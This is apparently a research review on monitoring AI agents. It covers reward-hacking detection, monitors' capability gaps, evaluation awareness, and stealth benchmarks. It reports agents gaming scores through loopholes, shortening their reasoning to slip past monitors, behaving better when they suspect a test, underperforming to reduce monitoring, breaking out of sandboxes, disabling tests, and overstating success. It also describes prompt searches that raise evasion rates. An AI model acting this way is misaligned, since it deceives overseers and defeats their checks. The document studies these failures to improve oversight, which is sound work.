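*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested monitors on this distinction, using an order-matching task like the one above. The agent must check four orders against delivery records and ignore two others that are not part of the job. It can see its score, the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. Two of its tools leave loopholes. One lets it remove orders from the report, so unfinished ones stop counting. The other lets it mark an order complete whether or not it has done the work.

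Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment, which revealed whether it had used either loophole. The next step was to find out whether this had raised the score. Kezendirane repaired the final state, by putting the removed orders back or clearing the unearned completion marks, and recalculated the score. If it dropped, the exploit had inflated it. Three scripted runs with six orders each illustrate the method:

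| What the agent did | Visible score | Real progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, three of them with mistakes, and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three orders and removed the other three from the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rows have the same visible score and the same real progress, but the top row is an honest failure and the other two are exploits. The labels describe only behaviour, so they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

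Kezendirane measured the monitors' task expertise directly, by having them do the job. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B in 2, and Llama 3.2 3B in none. All three then monitored the same 60 runs by a Llama 3.1 8B agent. The agent tried one of the exploits in 14 of these runs and failed honestly in 35. Kezendirane had fixed the prompt, the evidence and the 0.5 threshold for the main test in advance:

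| Monitor | Own success at the task | Exploits flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9/10 | 9/14 | 1/35 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2/10 | 4/14 | 0/35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0/10 | 0/14 | 0/35 | 0.50 |

This AUC compares the exploits only with the 29 honest failures whose visible score was higher than their real progress, since these look most like cheating.

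Rewriting the prompt did not bring the small models up to Gemini's level. With a different prompt, Llama 3.1 8B caught 13 of the 14 exploits, but it also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. Gemini caught between 6 and 11 exploits, depending on the prompt and the evidence, and never flagged more than 3 honest failures.

So the best worker was also the best monitor, which fits the argument for expertise. But with only 14 exploits, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini's AUC (0.66 to 0.93) overlaps with the interval for Llama 3.1 8B (0.53 to 0.77). Gemini also differs from the Llama models in size, training and general ability, so even a precise result could not have shown that skill at this task made it the better monitor. Kezendirane concludes only that a more capable model monitored better. Gemini was also stronger than the model it watched, whereas in trusted monitoring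 the monitor is usually the weaker model.

A further experiment suggests that the small model was prone to flagging ordinary work in general, and that its false alarms had little to do with mistaking failure for cheating. In 288 completed runs by a Llama 3.2 3B agent, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 48% of the honest failures but also 35% of the honest successes. In nearly all of those failures, the agent had done work without marking it complete, so the visible score understated its real progress.

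### An unfamiliar exploit

Kezendirane also scripted an exploit that none of the prompts mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 0.5. If it adds the two irrelevant orders to its report and completes them correctly, the score rises to four out of six, or 0.67, although it has made no further progress on its actual job.

Gemini flagged none of the first five runs of this kind, and none of 25 more in a follow-up. Its explanations usually described what the agent was doing, and 82 of the 100 in the follow-up mentioned the extra orders. In one of the prompts, Gemini was instructed to count only the two known exploits, so it was following instructions when it didn't flag these runs. But another prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, and Gemini still treated the runs as incomplete work.

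By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, given the task, the final report and the full record of actions, flagged all 25 follow-up runs and none of 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. But its explanations were all wrong, describing the agent as having removed required orders when it had added unnecessary ones. When Kezendirane also supplied a summary of what each action had changed, the model flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures as well.

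Anyone predicting the better monitor from task expertise would have been wrong here. Gemini could do the job and could see the extra work, but it didn't connect that work with the rising score. Llama's perfect record is only weak evidence that it is a good monitor, because all the runs came from one script. A monitor that reacts to any change in the list of orders might well flag legitimate changes too. Llama's explanation was also false, so a reviewer who checked it against the transcript could dismiss a correct alarm.

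The best detector for the known exploits was a check with two rules, one for each loophole, rather than a model. It caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure. This isn't surprising, since Kezendirane based the rules on the same definitions as the labels. The check also missed every run with the unfamiliar exploit. Still, it could catch the known exploits without understanding orders or deliveries, because someone who did understand them had already written down what the misbehaviour looked like.

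### Hints in place of expertise

Rules can also assist a monitor instead of replacing it. Ben-Levi and colleagues used automatic tools to add hints to transcripts. Some hints link related steps, such as writing a file and running it much later. Others mark actions that security scanners recognise as risky, or actions that fall outside a list of permitted actions, which a separate model draws up from the task description. The monitor then picks out the steps that deserve a closer look and scores the transcript on those steps alone.

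Ben-Levi and colleagues tested a two-stage monitor with and without hints, using six cheap models on 1,037 transcripts of well-hidden attacks in system administration. Hints raised AUC for all six models, by up to 0.21 among the weakest. At a 5% false-positive rate, hints raised the catch rate for five of the six, by up to 19 percentage points. The best model, Qwen3.6-Flash, still caught only 52% of the attacks with hints.

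The hints helped monitors notice attacks much more than they helped them flag attacks. In 621 of 1,200 misses without hints, the monitor had overlooked the attack altogether. With hints, monitors overlooked far fewer attacks, and the more capable monitors overlooked hardly any. But the hints turned only about a quarter of the 1,200 misses into catches. In most of the rest, the monitor now noticed the attack but either excused it or scored it too low.

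Ben-Levi and colleagues also varied the model used at each stage, with the hints in place. Using Qwen3.6-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini for both stages raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.81. Using it only to score the evidence produced 84% of that gain, while using it only to pick out the steps produced 21%. With hints, a weak model can apparently find most of the evidence, but judging it still takes a better model.

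This is roughly what we would expect if hints supply only part of an expert's knowledge. They can indicate that an action was risky or outside the task's terms, but not whether a competent engineer might have had a good reason for it. Ben-Levi and colleagues also added explanations of how the agent might be trying to deceive the monitor. With sceptical wording, GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate rose from 43% to 60%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 18% to 14%. With neutral wording, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 31%. These figures come from only 400 transcripts, half of them harmless, so small differences mean little. The attacks also predate the hints, and an agent with access to the tools' rules could try to avoid triggering them.

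### Variation by type of misbehaviour

The expertise a monitor needs also depends on what it is looking for. In an informal test with 20 programming tasks, only eight runs contained misbehaviour. In three of them, the agent read files of passwords and access keys on a thin pretext, and each of seven monitors caught at least one case. In four others, the agent wrote a backdoor that its instructions had presented as a documented feature, and all seven monitors missed every case. An eighth model with 27 billion parameters caught three of the four, although one of the seven that missed them was larger, with 70 billion. Eight runs are far too few to rank the models, but the difference between the two threats makes sense. Almost any reader would find it odd for an agent to open a password file, but would have to ask what the documented feature could allow to notice the backdoor.

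Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, made a much larger comparison, with six models and 5,021 responses. All the misbehaviour was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test of its work without completing the intended task. The table shows how often three of the models classified a response correctly at a threshold of 0.5:

| Type of misbehaviour | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5 Nano |
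|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the code that computes the score | 99.7% | 98.2% | 57.8% |
| Padding or dressing up an answer | 94.7% | 90.8% | 66.2% |
| Passing a check without a real solution | 91.7% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
| Interfering with the test environment | 67.4% | 53.7% | 79.1% |
| Deception | 92.1% | 89.8% | 90.4% |

GPT-5 Nano was the weakest of the six models overall, yet it did best on interference with the test environment, where the others struggled. These figures come from at most 43 responses, so they are rough. GPT-5 Nano also flagged 35% of all harmless responses, which probably explains some of its poor results elsewhere. Quan and colleagues did not test whether the models could do the underlying tasks, so it is unclear whether the pattern follows their expertise.

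Of the five models with complete results, all except GPT-5 Nano did worse on two collections of transcripts in which an agent had used tools over many steps. Their catch rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other material. Those transcripts also differ in length, subject and type of misbehaviour, so the drop has no single clear cause. However, they most resemble what a developer's monitor has to read.

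## Does it matter whether the watched model knows it is being watched?

It matters mainly because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which can make the measured catch rate misleading. An agent that knows about its monitor may also change how it works, for instance by writing down less of its reasoning. But this awareness is mostly a property of the agent, so it isn't obvious that it counts as a gap between the agent and its monitor.

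### What an agent might know

Situational awareness covers several kinds of knowledge, and an agent can have some without the others. It may know that it is an AI model, that its current task is a test, that a monitor reads its transcripts, and what that monitor can see. For example, a coding agent might know that its company monitors it and still mistake a test for real work.

An early benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset by Laine and colleagues (2024), tests several aspects of what a model knows about itself, including whether it can recognise an evaluation. In 2025, Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models tell evaluations from real use, according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025).

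Knowing that it is an AI doesn't by itself help an agent get past a monitor, and most of the recent figures are for test recognition. Researchers can study the effect of knowing about a monitor by telling the agent that there is one, as METR did when it asked agents to finish a side task unnoticed. It is harder to establish what an agent has worked out about its monitor's coverage. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic concedes that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe. If they do, researchers have less reason to be confident that models can't exploit gaps in that oversight.

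### Measuring test recognition

The simplest method is to count the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test. The result depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a lab that studies deception by AI models, put GPT-6 Astra through six scenarios that probed for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. OpenAI found such mentions in 9.6% of runs when it simulated Astra's use on its employees' past coding tasks. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.8%.

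Newer models mention tests more often. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic also reported a significant rise over earlier models for Claude Sonnet 5, which is not one of its most capable models, so the trend doesn't simply track general capability.

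An agent that called everything a test would score 100% on this measure, so the score needs to be compared with results from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI made in November 2026. They compared six models on a safety test called Respecting Warnings with the same models in similar real coding sessions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test attempts and in 5% to 24% of real ones. The models could tell the difference fairly well, but they also mistook some real work for a test.

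An agent can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for this, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity gives a direction, and the score of any new prompt is how far its activity points that way:

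$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\right), \qquad s(x) = a(x)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activity at one layer of the model when it reaches the end of prompt $x$, $x_i^{+}$ is a real-user prompt, and $x_i^{-}$ is the matching evaluator prompt. A high score means the model's activity looks more like its activity in real use.

This score separated real conversations from the questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet no model showed even weak signs of awareness in more than 6.1% of its answers, and the largest of the six showed the fewest. Across prompts, the score barely correlated with these signs. The models may recognize the benchmark without saying so, but the score may instead reflect differences in wording, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat.

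Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model recognizes a test and acts differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of which way those choices went or how much difference they made.

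### Working under a known monitor

The clearest example of an agent reacting to its monitor comes from the safety tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that just telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it shorten that reasoning disproportionately. This occasionally got it past monitors that read only its reasoning. An agent needs little skill at disguising its actions to do this, because it only has to leave the evidence out.

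OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model's work. Such reasoning makes behaviour harder to interpret, though it is not misbehaviour in itself. In some scenarios late in training, OpenAI found it so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in an alignment evaluation, or even in training.

Models sometimes reason this way unprompted. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its behaviour in training will affect later versions of itself. It appeared to defend goals it thought its developers shared, but a model could defend harmful goals in the same way. The finding concerns training, so it doesn't show how often agents think about monitors during ordinary work.

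### Better or worse behaviour in tests

The usual worry is that an agent behaves well only while it believes it is being tested, and some experiments that changed this belief support that worry. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning to remove or add awareness of being tested. The Decoder reports in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* that covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task, became more common when this awareness was removed and less common when it was added. Training in the same project had cut covert actions about thirtyfold, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that test recognition may have confounded that result.

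Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. But the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

In a later experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the prompt telling models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment with an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls the work tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests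 that its restraint may depend on whether a task looks like a trap.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite effect. All six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, probably because they recognised a test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In the latter case, they presumably took the warning itself for an attack. Infobae notes that the test and real cases matched only approximately.

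A model's mistaken belief that parts of its environment are simulated can also matter outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, cites past security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted beyond their permitted scope.

In other cases the effect looks small. Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" from test recognition and reasoning about grading in Claude Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation raised the reduction to about 57%, so test recognition that the models mentioned in their reasoning can't explain Astra's better record, though unmentioned recognition still could.

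### How a test can flatter a monitor

If an agent behaves better in a test, the developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves. The catch rate doesn't depend on that frequency, so it can still be accurate, but it becomes misleading when the agent holds back the misbehavior that is hardest to catch.

Suppose that an agent carries out 1,000 real tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them, carelessly in 40 and carefully in 60. The monitor catches 90% of the careless cases and 30% of the careful ones. The developer then sets the same 1,000 tasks as a test, and in half of the 100 cases the agent recognises the test and behaves well. The result depends on which half:

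| | Real use | Test, recognition unrelated to care | Test, recognition mostly in careful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless misbehaviour | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Careful misbehaviour | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Caught | 54 | 27 | 39 |
| Missed | 46 | 23 | 11 |
| Catch rate | 54% | 54% | 78% |

In the middle column the catch rate is accurate, although the developer sees only half as much misbehaviour as in real use. In the last column the monitor looks much better than it is, and real use would produce about four times as many misses as the test. If $w$ is the careful share of the misbehaviour, the catch rate is

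$$c = 0.9\,(1-w) + 0.3\,w$$

and the test has reduced $w$ from 0.6 to 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the pattern in the last column is plausible, since an agent that thinks about who might be reading its transcript is also well placed to notice a test.

Ordering the agent to misbehave, as METR did, makes it less likely that the agent will behave well. But the agent might still hide its actions less carefully than it can, which would make the monitor look stronger than it is. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a model might deliberately underperform in evaluations to reduce the monitoring it later faces.

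### Using real work instead

Building tests from real work can make them harder to recognise. For its simulation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took more than 54,000 past coding tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one. Another model simulated the tool responses. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol the real and simulated versions side by side and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning still mentioned an evaluation far more often than the reasoning in the original traffic did (9.6% against 0.76%), although other models had produced much of that traffic.

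Researchers can avoid the problem more directly by examining work that agents have already done for real users. One study did this with 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' own use. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written criteria. For every session marked severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case for the agent and then decided whether the verdict should stand. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overstatement of success. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and some reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

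These figures show that such behaviour occurs outside artificial scenarios, but they don't give a catch rate because we don't know how much misbehaviour the judge missed. That is one reason to plant known cases in real traffic. The study also can't reliably compare agents, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Hsu and Arnesen's figures show that an agent doing real work may not believe the work is real.

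### The monitor's side of the gap

Situational awareness does not fit well into a capability gap, which compares the same ability in two models. Time horizons can be compared because a model with a longer one is generally both a more capable agent and a better monitor. But a monitor gains little from knowing that it is an AI model or that it is being tested. Recognising a test could even make the results less reliable, if the monitor expected misbehaviour in tests and raised its suspicion scores accordingly.

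It would help the monitor to know the agent's setting, such as which systems the agent may use, who can give permission and what people there normally do. In one simulated task, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI counted this as serious misbehaviour because nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed it. But it might be normal at a company where engineers routinely use such tokens for debugging, and a monitor that didn't know the local practice would have to guess.

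Developers can supply some of this knowledge. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for metagaming in a hacking test, and told this monitor which target the agent was allowed to attack and which nearby service was a trap. A developer could measure how much such a briefing helps by running the same monitor on the same transcripts with and without it, at the same false-positive rate. The result would be in different units from any measure of the agent's awareness, so the developer couldn't subtract one from the other to get a single gap.

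Briefing the monitor may not make up for the agent knowing it is being watched. According to Kezendirane, Kale and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's awareness of monitoring hurt monitors more than extra knowledge of the agent's tasks helped them. But a fuller briefing that also covered the workplace's permissions and customs might help more.

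## Is hiding misbehaviour a separate skill from general ability?

Hiding misbehaviour seems to be at least partly a separate skill. General ability helps an agent finish a harmful task, but it doesn't reliably make the finished task harder for a monitor to spot. The most capable models have not always been the stealthiest. However, most of the agents in the early studies made little effort to hide, so those results reflect how the agents usually behave more than how well they could hide if they tried.

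### Finishing the task and escaping notice

An agent gets away with a harmful task only if it completes the task and the monitor then misses it. The chance of both is

$$P(\text{uncaught}) = P(\text{completed}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{completed})$$

The first factor depends largely on general competence. The second is the miss rate for completed misbehaviour. It comes closer to measuring concealment skill, provided that the monitor and its false-positive rate stay the same. Here are three invented agents facing the same monitor:

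| Agent | Completed | Missed, if completed | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| C | 40% | 90% | 36% |

In the earlier example, agent B gets away with more than agent A only because it completes more. Agent C has the same uncaught share as B, but the monitor catches most of what B completes and almost nothing of what C completes. If C became as competent as B, its uncaught share would rise to 81%.

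A low uncaught share is ambiguous too, because a model can fail a long, difficult task even if it is good at hiding. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the tests that Google DeepMind used to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The reviewers thought the tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the stealth of a highly skilled human, but warned that a poor result on the main long test of strategic stealth "is not diagnostic of stealth alone".

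Looking only at completed tasks removes that problem but can introduce another, because a stronger agent completes a different mix of tasks. Suppose that two agents each try a quiet side task 100 times and a conspicuous one 100 times:

| | Weaker agent: completed | Weaker agent: missed | Stronger agent: completed | Stronger agent: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet task | 80 | 40 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
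| Conspicuous task | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Both | 90 | 41 (46%) | 190 | 78 (41%) |

The stronger agent hides better on each task, but the monitor misses less of its misbehaviour overall because nearly half of the tasks it completes are conspicuous. For a fair comparison, the agents should therefore be compared task by task.

### Working backdoors and completed side tasks

In the Backdoor Code game, a Houdini wins only if its backdoor works and the Guard fails to flag it. Engels and colleagues gave each Houdini up to five tries per program to write a working backdoor, and took the majority of five Guard judgements as the verdict. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than the working backdoors of less capable models.

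So Houdinis improved steeply in this game because of the first factor. That is still a problem for a developer, because more backdoors get past the Guard even if its catch rate stays the same.

The finding is limited because it pools all the programs. Stronger models may have managed backdoors in harder programs, where a flaw might be easier or harder to see. The game also included no model stronger than a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. In the party game Mafia, by contrast, more capable models did better as the hidden player, even though that player has no code to get working and wins largely by avoiding suspicion. General ability may help a model talk its way out of suspicion more than it helps it disguise code.

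METR's study is harder to interpret. METR reran its analysis on completed side tasks alone, which excludes runs where the agent failed or refused. OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused some of the more harmful-looking side tasks, which lowered its uncaught share without making it any worse at hiding. GPT-5 failed its side task in only 9% of runs.

The catch rates given earlier for hidden reasoning, 52% for GPT-5 and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cover only completed side tasks. METR cautions against comparing the two directly because they come from different sets of runs, so the lower rate for GPT-5 doesn't necessarily mean that it hides better. METR charted the results for each pairing of agent and monitor but did not fit a trend to them, so it is unclear whether the miss rate for completed tasks rises with the agent's time horizon.

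In most of the cases the monitors missed, the agent did little to disguise its misbehaviour. Even GPT-5, the most capable agent in the study, often behaved very suspiciously. When the strongest monitors failed, it was usually because the agent had worked out an answer in its hidden reasoning, as it could in the fruit-counting task. METR wants future tests to measure this ability separately from the ability to change something on a computer without alerting the monitor. In principle, a perfect monitor could always detect such a change. But a high miss rate on tasks the agent can solve in hidden reasoning would be weak evidence of its skill at making its actions look ordinary.

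### Agents that hardly tried

One objection to both studies is that nobody had trained or tuned the agents to hide misbehaviour. The results therefore show what the agents did with little encouragement, but don't establish an upper limit on what they could do.

METR accepts this, and adds that it has no strong reason to think ordinary training makes a model good at such tasks. If that is right, it could explain why concealment in Backdoor Code didn't improve with general ability. It would also mean a model could quickly get better at concealment if something in its training rewarded it.

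Better prompting can greatly increase how often a model escapes notice. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports results from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that pairs each long main task with a harmful side task. The stealth rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the side task and stays below the monitor's threshold, which is the same quantity as the uncaught share above. When the monitor could see its reasoning, Mythos 5 had a stealth rate near zero with the standard prompt. An automated search for a better prompt raised the rate to 9.2%. The model didn't attempt the side task any more often, so the increase came from evading the monitor.

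Anthropic also trained the model on examples of successful sabotage, but this helped less than the prompt did and made the model decline the side task more often. Even the best prompt gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, since a longer search or different training might produce more successes. But the successes were concentrated in a small set of tasks, so the 9.2% result doesn't show a general ability to get past monitors.

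How much a standard test underestimates stealth also varies from model to model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a similar prompt search in LinuxArena, where the agent does software work on a real Linux machine. The search increased stealth markedly for almost every model. Mythos 5.1 gained the most, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero whatever the prompt. A ranking based on standard prompts could therefore put the models in the wrong order.

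### Stealth rates of current models

The September tests used the best prompt found for each model, and a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own internal traffic. Mythos 5.1 did well at evading it:

| Test | Mythos 5.1's stealth rate | Compared with the other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, reasoning visible to the monitor | 16–17% | Level with Mythos Preview, above the rest |
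| SHADE-Arena, reasoning hidden | About 25% | Slightly below Mythos Preview |
| LinuxArena, with extended reasoning | About 13% | Highest |
| LinuxArena, without extended reasoning | About 22% | Highest |

In all four tests, the large majority of attempts still failed or got caught.

These rates don't rise steadily with general capability. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it appeared in June, but it was no stealthier than the older Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, scoring 14.4% to Mythos Preview's 15.5% with reasoning hidden. In an early version of the Linux test, Mythos 5 never got past a monitor that reasoned before giving its score. The June and September figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic changed both the monitor and the prompts. Outside AI monitoring, *StealthBench* (2026) tested eight models from several developers on security work and found task-solving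 and stealth to be "largely independent axes".

The newest models seem to be getting stealthier, though. Mythos 5.1 led on LinuxArena. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the more capable Mythos 5.2 has even stronger covert capabilities, although Anthropic doesn't think they are strong enough to overturn its argument that the risk is low.

Some of this increase may come from finishing more side tasks. In the LinuxArena setting where Mythos 5.1 was stealthiest, it completed about half of the side tasks. Its stealth rate was 22%, so the monitor missed roughly 44% of the completed ones. Mythos 5.1 completed more side tasks than any other model under similar prompts, so it could have had the highest stealth rate without being better at hiding. To check this, we would need each model's completion rate and the share of its completed side tasks that the monitor missed.

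The ranking can also change with the test. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos 5 better at completing harmful side tasks undetected than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic, which published the Institute's findings beside its own, had found Mythos 5 worse than Mythos Preview. Against a weak monitor that read only its actions, Mythos 5 completed over 60% of side tasks and kept the monitor's AUC below 0.6, not far above guessing. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some side tasks.

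Anthropic thinks that differences in the tasks and monitors most likely explain the disagreement. That is plausible, and the Institute lists simple tasks and limited tuning of both agent and monitor among its caveats. This explanation means that a stealth rate describes an agent, a monitor and a set of tasks together. A developer can't assume that the rate from one test will hold for another monitor, or even that the same model will rank first.

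Two narrower tests avoid the completion problem because the model has no side task to finish. In one, the Institute measured how often models obeyed restrictions on what their reasoning could contain. Mythos Preview did so 78% of the time, Mythos 5 64% and Opus 4.8 30%. In the other, an investigator model tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation. The older Opus 4.6 was among the best at keeping it, along with Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, though no model did very well. Neither test measures skill at disguising actions. But in each, an older model did at least about as well as the more capable Mythos 5, which is hard to explain if skill at hiding is just general ability.

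### Ability and inclination

An agent that could hide misbehaviour might never want to misbehave. The formula can be extended to make room for this:

$$P(\text{uncaught}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{completed})$$

The first factor is the agent's inclination to misbehave in real use, but in a stealth test it is mostly obedience, because the researchers have told the agent to do the harmful task. A refusal lowers the stealth rate but doesn't show how well the agent would have hidden its misbehaviour. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats the ability to act without detection as part of a model's "means", which a developer should assess regardless of its beliefs about the model's intentions.

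Recent Claude models show that a model can be high on one factor and low on another. Mythos 5 attempted the SHADE-Arena side task in nearly every run, yet it was one of the least stealthy models when the monitor could read its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was much stealthier, but Anthropic found no strategic evasion of oversight when it monitored the model's internal use. It did find that the model worked around safeguards to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

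Models can also become less inclined to misbehave while their covert capabilities grow. Help Net Security describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A developer who tracked a single combined score might have seen steady improvement and missed the growth in covert capabilities. The lower rates may not fully carry over to real use, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

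The two measurements also depend on each other. A clean monitoring record is good evidence about an agent's inclination to misbehave only if the monitor would have caught the misbehaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves ten times and the monitor has the same chance of missing it each time. If that chance is 40%, the probability that all ten incidents go unnoticed is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000, so a clean record nearly rules out ten incidents. If the chance is 95%, the probability is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so a clean record is the most likely outcome even when the agent has misbehaved ten times.

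## How can a study tell which kind of gap causes the failures?

A study can separate the possible causes by first setting aside misses unrelated to ability, then comparing models that differ in one ability but match on the others. This comparison is difficult because models that are better at one thing are usually better at most things, so each kind of gap can look like a good predictor of misses on its own.

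### The limit of a single transcript

Some harmful transcripts look exactly like harmless ones, and no monitor can tell those apart, however capable it is. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) extends this to less extreme cases with a limit on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless transcripts left unflagged. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of harmless transcripts, $P_1$ the distribution of harmful ones, and $A$ the set of transcripts that the monitor leaves unflagged. Then balanced accuracy is

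$$\text{BA} = \tfrac12\left[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\right] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\right]$$

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that $P_0(A) - P_1(A)$ can take for any set $A$. It is 0 when harmful and harmless transcripts look alike, and 1 when they never overlap. It follows that

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\text{TV}$$

A monitor reaches this ceiling if it flags exactly those transcripts that are likelier to come from the harmful group. Here is an invented example:

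| Kind of transcript | Share of harmless transcripts | Share of harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | 80% | 40% |
| Looks odd | 20% | 30% |
| Contains blatant evidence | 0% | 30% |

Flagging everything except the routine-looking transcripts gives the largest difference, so TV is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and balanced accuracy can be at most 70%. A monitor that does this reaches 70%, with a catch rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%.

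Reviewers usually can't handle that many false alarms. By the same inequality, the catch rate can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, so with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit would be 40.1%. But the monitor in this example could catch only about 30%, because it could flag the blatant transcripts but almost none of the odd ones.

### Splitting up the shortfall

A monitor can fall short of 100% because the evidence isn't there, because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the evidence, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Xu writes this as a sum:

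$$1 - \text{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\text{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12(\text{TV} - \text{TV}_K)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\text{TV}_K - \text{BA}\right)}_{\text{utilisation}}$$

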